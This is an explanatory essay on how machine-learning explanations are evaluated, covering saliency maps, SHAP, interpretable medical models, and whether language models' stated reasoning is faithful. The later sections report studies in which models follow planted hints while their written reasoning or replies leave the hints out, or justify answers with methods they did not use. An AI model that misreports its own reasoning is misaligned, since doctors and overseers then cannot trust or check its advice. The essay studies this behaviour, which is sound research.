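A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned 2,400 euros a month instead of 2,100. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in a 2018 article. To generate an explanation, software searches for an input that is as close as possible to the real one but falls on the other side of the decision cut-off.

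A counterfactual explanation is easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the 2,400 euros and see whether the decision changes. But there are usually many counterfactuals. The applicant might also have succeeded with a smaller debt or two more years in her job, and the bank chooses which to mention. Some changes are useless to her, such as being ten years younger. Others would bring further changes with them, since a better-paid job would be a new job, and that may count against her in the model. With images, the smallest change that alters the output is often scattered across pixels and too faint to see, so it doesn't help a radiologist even though it is a true counterfactual.

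### Maps that outlive what the network learned

People tend to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this is unsafe. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and made a new map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

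Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the network, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however much they destroyed. In maps from integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative contributions soon disappeared, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, so a person looking at the map might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

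In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Some of the maps looked very like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning from data.

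*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images. Guided backpropagation passed the test on tasks designed so that only one of several objects determined the label. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still be usable on another, but a hospital would have to find out which kind of images it has.

Developers of new methods now run the test on their own work. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps change substantially as more of the network becomes random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which describes an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, finds the same for its own maps and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong. A program that turned a network's weights into a meaningless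 pattern of dots would also pass, because new weights would produce new dots. Newer methods have fixed the failure that Adebayo and colleagues found, but passing their test is only a minimum requirement.

### When methods disagree

A developer can run several explanation methods on the same prediction and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

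The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several based on gradients, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news texts by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For a network trained on criminal defendants' records, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes produced rankings that tended to run in opposite directions. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

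Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME gave the small alarm's features 23 and 33 points, SHAP gave them 20 and 30, and removing each feature in turn gives 30 and 40. All three calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and users rarely know which of these they are asking for. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods, 86% of the answers about how to choose between them either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

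*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to solve disagreement between explanation methods by training a network for agreement as well as accuracy. This could work because the network becomes simpler near each case, and so easier to explain faithfully. But two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so agreement alone doesn't show that either is faithful.

### What a share can't tell a user

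A positive SHAP share doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the prediction, and a share of zero doesn't mean that the feature makes no difference, though many users read them that way. Suppose an alarm uses only temperature, its average prediction is 10%, and it predicts 60% for a patient at 39°C. SHAP must give temperature all 50 points of the difference because there is no other feature. The alarm might predict 70% at 39.5°C, or it might predict 40% because the few patients that hot in the records mostly had heatstroke, but temperature's share at 39°C is 50 points either way. Another patient, whose prediction equals the average, gets a share of zero even if half a degree more would set off the alarm.

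*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and an average or reference prediction. It is linear if, roughly, when features don't interact, each one gets the share it would have had if the model had used that feature alone.

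Suppose a user wants to tell two kinds of behaviour apart near a given case, such as a prediction that rises with temperature and one that falls. For any such pair, there are models of both kinds that receive exactly the same shares. If the user judges by the shares alone, then in the worst case

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin, since a coin scores 0.5 on each. The theorem requires a model flexible enough to bend sharply away from the case, and ordinary neural networks are.

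A worst case might never occur in practice, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets. They moved each feature up and down a little to see how the prediction changed, then checked whether a user could have inferred the same from the shares. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data. On images, where each pixel counted as a feature, every method was close to guessing.

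*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which the difficulty comes from one group of correlated features. It also proposes giving a share to the group as a whole, which avoids this difficulty. In the small alarm, for example, "age and blood pressure together, 50 points" is complete and hides nothing about how the two interact, but it gives the doctor less information.

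SHAP still correctly divides up the difference between this patient's prediction and the average one, but it doesn't tell a doctor how a different temperature would have changed the prediction. The theorem applies to today's networks as well. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that the doctor, or more likely the developers, change the temperature and run the model again, many times if necessary. Cooke and colleagues' 2026 tests with edited chest X-rays are an example of this approach.

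Developers who want to hide something can also manipulate explanations so that a biased model appears to be fair.

### Models that people can read

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models, which people can read directly, instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main argument is that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, developers could use the explanation instead of the model. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, a user who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust it in any.

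This argument works well against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but less well against more limited ones. For example, the statement "The score would have been below the cut-off at a temperature of 37.5°C" can be exactly true of a network without containing enough information to replace it.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the secret reoffending score. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that the score was racially biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that used race could imitate one that used only the other two. (A score that doesn't use race can still treat groups unfairly, but the remedy would be different.)

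Interpretable models have practical advantages too. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the model would see that she has to consider the seriousness herself. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries for each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake for a given defendant is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Rudin reports that a list of three rules using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending equally well, and it needs far fewer entries.

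In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that people can understand, even if they aren't fully faithful to how the system works. He again compares these systems to judges, whose stated reasons we accept without asking about their neurons. Similarly, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as wanting to win and knowing the rules, though nothing in its circuits closely resembles a desire. Zerilli argues that an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it describes the system in roughly these terms and tracks how it behaves.

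Whether Zerilli's standard rules out the explanations that worry Rudin depends on how much of a system's behaviour an explanation has to track. An explanation of COMPAS in terms of race might track the scores of actual defendants quite well. But it also implies that changing only the race on a defendant's file would change the score, and if Rudin's guess is right, the score would stay the same. If the standard covers altered cases like this one, it rules out most of the explanations that worry Rudin, and applying it doesn't require anyone to understand the weights.

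### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for reading a model comes from a mid-1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for patients who aren't very ill, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

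Another method in the project was less accurate but produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This makes no medical sense, so the researchers asked the doctors about it. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. When they arrive with pneumonia, hospitals consider them high-risk and often send them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients.

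The rule therefore described the records correctly but was dangerous as a guide to admission. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk of death. The patients in the test set also received intensive care, so the prediction is accurate and perfectly calibrated. If the hospital then uses it to send 1,000 such patients home, 200 die instead of 50. More testing of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the rule improves predictions at every hospital that treats asthma patients this way.

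The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected this mistake, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also got prompt, intensive treatment, and the network would have recommended sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive.

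Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g is a fixed rescaling of the risk and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that training fits to one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a function fitted to a pair of features. Because the model only adds these terms, people can plot each one and read it separately. This model had 46 features and 10 pairs, so 56 graphs describe it completely.

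The graph for asthma showed the old pattern. In others, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana says heart disease did as well. He believes the 1990s network had learned these patterns too, but the rule-based system hadn't, so nobody had known to look for them. The graphs also exposed oddities in the records. About 91% of patients, for example, had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the hospitals had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

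Caruana and colleagues could repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Caruana says that deleting asthma from the data before training wouldn't be enough, and recommends keeping such features and correcting the trained model. He doesn't say why, but a likely reason is that other features, such as wheezing, would pick up part of the pattern. Redrawing the graph requires knowing how many asthma patients would have died without special treatment, which the records don't show. Whether the term needs repair depends on the model's use, and an insurer that wants to know how many patients will survive should leave it unchanged.

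Reading the model exposed the strange rule about asthma, but doctors had to explain it. For chest pain and heart disease, the explanation is still a guess by analogy with asthma. Nobody seems to have checked whether the neural network had also learned the asthma rule. The developers could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compared the predictions. A modern computer could quickly repeat this test for all 46 features, and Bilodeau and colleagues' results suggest that it would be more dependable than SHAP. Testing all 1,035 pairs of features would also be feasible, though somebody would have to read the results. The advantage of a readable model is that developers can notice a strange rule without first knowing what to test for.

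### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The 1990s researchers believed they were giving up accuracy for safety. Lundberg and Lee assume the same trade-off when they write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some kinds of interpretability into vision models without losing those gains. Her main claim is that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful features, such as ages and blood counts.

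Caruana and colleagues' results support her. These are their AUROCs for predicting death from pneumonia and, in a much larger dataset, whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days:

| | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M did best on one task and nearly tied for best on the other. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four, did worst on both, so accuracy depended on which readable model the developers chose. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana writes that the GA2M was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

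Rudin also argues that being able to read a model can help make the next one better. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models led her team to errors in the data, and correcting these improved performance much more than switching algorithms did.

Her evidence comes from tables of data and predates the largest current networks, so it can't settle the question for X-rays or free text. The second version of Epic's sepsis alarm was more complex than the first and did better, but nobody reported how well a carefully built readable model would have done on the same patients, which is the comparison needed to resolve the dispute.

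*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. It predicts that this rule would keep opaque models out of nearly all such decisions. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because nobody can try every possible model. A hospital could more reasonably ask its supplier to train a good interpretable model on the same records and report both results. If the two are equally accurate, the hospital loses no accuracy by choosing the one its doctors can inspect. If the opaque model is clearly better, the hospital has to weigh the errors it would avoid against the bad rules in the model that it might never find.

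### Good news and bad news from an explanation

The asthma rule shows that an explanation can reveal a danger that test results miss. The system's results were excellent and would have stayed so until hospitals started using it to send patients home, but someone who could read the rule saw the danger before any patient was harmed.

An unfaithful method can't give this protection, even when its output is reassuring. Suppose a developer makes saliency maps for a chest X-ray network and finds that they all highlight the lungs. By Bayes's rule, this should raise her confidence only as far as the ratio

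P(maps highlight the lungs | the network uses the lungs) / P(maps highlight the lungs | it uses something else)

exceeds 1. If her method mostly traces outlines, it will highlight the ribs and lungs whether the network uses them or the letter in the corner, a shortcut that real networks have learned. The ratio is then close to 1, and she should trust the network no more than she did before.

An explanation that points to a flaw is easier to use than a reassuring one, because she can check it without relying on the method that produced it. If a map highlights the letter, she can cover the letter and run the network again. If the score drops sharply, she has found a bad rule, even if the explanation method is wrong half the time. If the score doesn't change, she has lost only a few minutes.

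## Language models that state their own reasons

A doctor can ask a language model how much enoxaparin, a blood thinner, to give a patient whose kidneys are failing. The model replies with a dose and an explanation of why that dose is right, so she doesn't need a separate explanation method such as SHAP. Many of the systems that professionals consult in 2026 work this way. Their explanations are much easier to read than a list of feature shares, but they may be no more accurate about what produced the recommendation than a saliency map that only traces the outlines in an image.

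### How a model produces its reasons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the text so far, it holds a long list of numbers called a vector. At first this vector records little more than which token it belongs to. The model's layers then add information to it, some of which comes from the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

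P(token i) = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

If the only possible tokens were "infection", "virus" and "allergy", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of human writing, and later to produce replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. It generates its reasons the same way it generates its recommendation. After the words "I recommend this because", it produces a continuation that its training has made probable, and nothing in the process compares that continuation with the calculations behind the recommendation.

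In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a faithful explanation must identify the factors that influenced the answer and correctly describe how they led to it, but need not record every calculation. They think even this is difficult for language models, because many of their calculations happen in parallel, while a text can describe only one sequence of steps at a time. A model asked for the square root of 144 may retrieve a memorised fact and carry out a calculation at the same time. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its written working, it may still answer 12.

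### Reasons written before the answer, and after it

A model can write its reasons after giving an answer. Those reasons can't have influenced the answer, so they are accurate only if the model reconstructs how it reached it. A model can also write its reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer, because the model uses every token it has written to produce the next one. If it has written "25 + 144 = 169", it can take the square root of 169 without working out the sum again. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they reply.

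A model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it writes first. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity while the models were writing. The models had often settled on an answer early, and the rest of the reasoning made little difference to it.

### Planting a hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested models' stated reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice exam questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion and an answer hidden in what looked like technical data about the question. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning would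 mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models, and a model's size was a poor predictor of it. The kind of hint mattered more than size. The reasoning acknowledged 79% of hints that came from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of hints that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

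DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its acknowledgment rate was 75% in the second, almost twice as high as in the first. Young's hints were more explicit, and the company may have updated the model in between. The scoring method also affects the rate. Young's main judge, a language model, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases, while a second procedure, which combined keyword rules with three other models, found 83% for the same cases. A doctor therefore can't use a percentage from such an experiment to work out how often her own adviser leaves something out, but the experiments do show that omissions are common in many models.

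A doctor may also see less than the researchers did, because many products show the reply but hide or shorten the reasoning. In his other paper, Young searched the reasoning and the replies for words connected with the hint. In 55% of the cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply, while in only 0.5% they appeared in the reply but not in the reasoning. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of its 819 replies. Word searches are crude, and a short reply is less likely to contain a match, but a doctor who read only these replies would have seen no sign of the hint.

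Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different justification each time. Newer models aren't necessarily easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

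### Tests on medical questions

Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 22% depended on the reasoning being a true account of what the model did. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 (40%) did.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 medical exam questions. When they added a wrong hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", the models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of the wrong-hint cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. The researchers also blanked out the part of each question that one step of the model's stated reasoning relied on, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

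Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers, then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23% of the deletions changed the answer. Deletions changed correct answers less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that correct answers can come from shortcuts that the model afterwards justifies in medical language.

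A less worrying explanation is that clear cases produce low scores, and doctors and models also tend to get these cases right. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia whenever at least three of five signs are present. If a patient has all five, deleting any one leaves four, and the diagnosis stays the same. The doctor would score 0 out of 5 on this test even though she counted every sign. If the patient has exactly three signs, deleting any of those would change the diagnosis.

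Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed facts in medical questions, for example by turning "acute" into "chronic" or altering the patient's age. Across the 11 fairly small models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 73% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the stated reasoning about the edited fact. The unchanged answers are not a concern, because two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A faithful explanation might also omit an age that made no difference to the answer. But when asked about *chronic* mountain sickness, one model wrote several steps about the acute kind, which is an error rather than an omission.

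Xu and colleagues also found that damaging the written reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and that the models were just as accurate without it. A model can often answer an exam question from memory, so these results may not hold for problems that take several steps. Barez and colleagues think reasoning is more likely to affect the answer on harder tasks, where the model needs it.

### Leaving something out, or making something up

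*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes the best case against the hint experiments. It argues that researchers have been too quick to call reasoning unfaithful when it omits a hint, because the reasoning may only be incomplete, as any short text is.

Suppose a colleague suggests lupus to a doctor, who then looks for signs of it, finds three, and records them as the reasons for her diagnosis. Her notes don't mention the colleague, but the three signs did lead her to the diagnosis. Zaman and Srivastava similarly found that a hint the reasoning never mentioned could still affect a language model's answer by changing what the reasoning said. When they replaced the entire reasoning with three dots in cases that had failed the hint test, more than 20% of the answers changed in many of their experiments, and 60% changed in one, so those answers had depended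 on the written reasoning.

They then let models answer each question many times. For one model and one kind of hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that the model could have mentioned the hint but often left it out. For the other two kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

The 90% figure is less reassuring for someone who reads only one reply. If each attempt has probability p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This reaches 89% when p is 13%, so a doctor who asks once could still have an 87% chance of getting a reply that doesn't mention the hint.

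Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. How much the omission matters depends on what is missing. If the colleague's suggestion made the doctor overlook two signs that pointed away from lupus, her notes would be accurate but misleading.

### Reading the model's internal computation

Some researchers look for the causes of an answer in the numbers inside the model. This work is called mechanistic interpretability. A single number in a vector rarely means anything by itself, so they look for patterns across many numbers that become stronger when a particular concept is involved. They call such a pattern a feature (here the word doesn't mean an input such as age or blood pressure). If the direction d represents kidney failure, its strength in a vector h is

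h · d = Σ hᵢdᵢ

If d and h had only two numbers each, say d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the strength would be 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.

A strong feature may have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for an effect with a causal intervention, in which they change the feature and let the rest of the model run. They can remove the feature by replacing h with h − (h · d)d. In the toy case, this gives (3.2, −2.4), where the feature's strength is zero. If the recommendation changes, the feature helped produce the original one.

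Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used methods of this kind in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the sum, as if adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", and the other worked out that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 must end in 5. Together these give 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also describe a trigonometry problem to which Lindsey's team had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that included the value 0.8, but its internal features indicated that it had found that value by working backwards from 4.

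Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They change a vector slightly at one layer ℓ and measure how much this moves the vectors at the final layer, both for the same token and for later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix

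J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ ]

Multiplying a vector from layer ℓ by the matrix J_ℓ estimates the vector's usual effect on the final layer. The model's last step then turns the result into a ranked list of words. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

These lists show only a small part of the model's internal activity, but it seems to be an important part. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. If a doctor typed in her own guess of lupus, this method might detect "lupus" inside the model even if the reply never mentioned her guess. Gurnee and colleagues say the method captures these representations only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token,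 and its lists are mostly unreadable for the first third of the model's layers.

Researchers with access to a model's weights can today explain only fragments of a particular recommendation. They may be able to show that one concept was active and that removing it would have changed the advice, but they can't list everything that produced the advice. Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed methods are hard to apply to large models, that less demanding ones often find only correlations, and that an intervention can disturb more than intended. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had used such interventions to test a model's internal representations. A doctor who uses a commercial model can't run these tests herself, because the company doesn't give her access to the weights.

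### Explanation as a search

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that an adviser might fail to explain its recommendation even if it knew exactly why the recommendation was right. The paper uses "explanation" to mean giving someone reasons to accept a claim, rather than describing what produced the claim.

In one model of explanation, a person's knowledge is a network of connected concepts. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept the listener already knows and build a path from it to the new one. For example, an engineer who wants to explain a random forest to a doctor could start from the practice of asking for second opinions. An engineer who starts from the mathematics instead may run out of time before thinking of this comparison.

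Suppose the explainer knows N concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares K of them with the listener without knowing which. He tries them one at a time in no particular order. The average number of attempts he needs is

E(T) = N / (K + 1)

With N = 300, this is 150 attempts if they share one concept, 100 if they share two, and 30 if they share nine. The first few shared concepts save the most time and each further one saves less, so the formula does not have the threshold Truong and colleagues describe, beyond which more shared knowledge makes explanation much quicker.

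Attempts take time, so at some point it is rational to give up. Suppose the listener begins by treating every possible amount of shared knowledge as equally likely. Each failure is evidence that the two sides share little. By Bayes's rule, the chance that attempt t succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed is 1/(t + 1), which is a half on the first attempt and a third on the second. If understanding is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, the tenth attempt, with a chance of 1 in 11, isn't worth making. Yet if nine of the other 299 concepts are shared, the first nine attempts all fail about 76% of the time. In those cases the two sides are right to stop, even though an explanation exists and both are honest and willing. A listener who started out more confident of finding common ground would keep trying for longer.

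Truong and colleagues present these conditions as the most favourable, because the explainer can reach any concept at any time and the listener accepts any path, however long. But the explainer also searches blindly, which is a disadvantage. A good teacher asks what the class already knows, and a language model trained on medical textbooks can guess fairly well which concepts a doctor has.

They also conclude that experts find it harder to explain things the more they know. This follows only if the number of concepts the expert and listener share (K) stays the same while the number the expert knows (N) grows. If the listener knows a tenth of the expert's concepts, the expert needs about 10 attempts on average, whether he knows 300 concepts or 3,000.

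The model shows that willingness and shared knowledge don't guarantee an explanation. Truong and colleagues infer that users will sometimes have to choose between rejecting good advice and accepting it on trust. They recommend that AI systems earn this trust as calculators have, through independent verification and a record of reliability in a particular field. Such trust can therefore still rest on evidence. When an explanation fails, a doctor can also check the advice itself.

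### Evidence that a user can check

Suppose the language model recommends giving the patient enoxaparin once a day instead of twice. Its stated reason is that failing kidneys clear the drug slowly, and it cites the drug's US prescribing information. The doctor checks that document, which does recommend this change when creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 ml per minute. She looks up the patient's result, which is 22.

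She now has good grounds for the lower dose, whether the model reasoned about kidneys, recalled a similar exam question or followed a hint. She can't verify the model's explanation of how it reached its answer, but she can check the cited evidence about the drug and the patient in two minutes. Even an unfaithful explanation can therefore be useful if it directs her to evidence she can check.

Language models sometimes cite documents that don't exist or don't support the claim, so a citation is weak evidence until the user has opened the document and checked it against the claim.

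Accurate citations can also support a bad recommendation if the model has left out the evidence against it. The hint experiments matter most to her here, because asking "I think this is lupus, do you agree?" gives the model a hint. The reply may list three real signs of lupus, with real sources, and omit two findings that count against it. She can reduce this risk by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning her guess, and by asking what evidence would point to a different diagnosis.

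Some recommendations cannot be checked against a source. If a model estimates from a patient's whole record that he has a 30% chance of returning to hospital within a month, no document contains the right answer, and the doctor has to rely on how accurate such estimates have been in the past. Checking one recommendation also gives her little evidence about the next. If she has checked 30 of the model's citations and found them all sound, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

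## Whether explanations help users trust the right outputs

A doctor who is told that failing kidneys clear enoxaparin slowly can check this explanation against the prescribing information and the patient's blood results. Only experiments can show whether people check explanations in this way, and whether they then reject more of the bad advice than of the good. Most experiments so far have tested members of the public on tasks such as judging beer reviews, meals or used cars. Explanations have often made participants more likely to follow advice, but seldom better at choosing which advice to follow.

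### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or override it, which gives four outcomes:

| | User follows the advice | User overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right answer | Right answer spoiled (underuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error accepted (overreliance) | Error caught |

Reliance is appropriate when the user follows right advice and overrides wrong advice. Overriding wrong advice guarantees the right answer only when there are two possible answers. A doctor choosing among ten diagnoses may replace one mistake with another.

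The table describes what people do, but many experiments also ask participants to rate how much they trust the system. These ratings can differ from behavior, as when a doctor follows an alarm she distrusts because her hospital insists on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on the right outputs.

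### When overriding pays

Suppose a decision-support system is right in 90 of 100 cases. A user overrides it in 12 of the 100, correcting 5 errors and replacing 7 right answers with wrong ones. She ends up with 90 + 5 − 7 = 88 right answers, two fewer than if she had followed every recommendation.

She is quite good at spotting errors. If she had picked 12 cases to override at random, she would on average have corrected 1.2 errors and spoiled 10.8 right answers, leaving about 80 of 100 answers correct. She caught four times as many errors but still made the results worse, because the adviser's right answers outnumber its errors by nine to one. When there are two possible answers, overriding improves her chances only if the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. With this adviser, she therefore needs a sign of trouble that is more than nine times as likely to accompany wrong advice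 as right advice.

Suppose the adviser now explains its advice. If she still overrides it 12 times, but the explanations lead her to correct 7 errors and spoil 5 right answers, she ends up with 92 right answers. But the explanations might only reassure her, so that she overrides half as often and is no better at choosing when to do so. She then corrects 2.5 errors and spoils 3.5 right answers on average, and ends up with 89. Her accuracy rises in both cases, but the explanations help her decide which outputs to trust only in the first. Reassurance alone could never take her past 90, which she would get by always following the advice.

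One can tell these effects apart by subtracting the share of wrong outputs she follows from the share of right ones she follows. At first she follows 83 of 90 right outputs (92%) and 5 of 10 wrong ones (50%), a gap of 42 percentage points. The gap widens to 64 points with the useful explanations and shrinks to 21 with the reassuring ones.

Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the 5 errors she corrects are missed infections, and the 7 she introduces give healthy patients a mild antibiotic. With the earlier values of 4 for a missed infection and 1 for an unnecessary antibiotic, the net gain is 5 × 4 − 7 × 1 = 13. She would then be right to override, even though her accuracy falls to 88%.

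### How researchers measure reliance

Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed only compare the final decision with the advice. This method can't show whether the advice had any effect, since someone who agrees with a correct recommendation may have already known the answer.

Another ten experiments use a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Participants answer, see the advice, and then answer again. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of the time that a participant switches to the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage of the time that she keeps her answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. For example, if she started out wrong and got right advice 20 times, and switched to the right answer 12 times, her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she started out right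 and got wrong advice 8 times, and kept her answer 6 times, her relative self-reliance is 75%. The other two experiments measure more broadly whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

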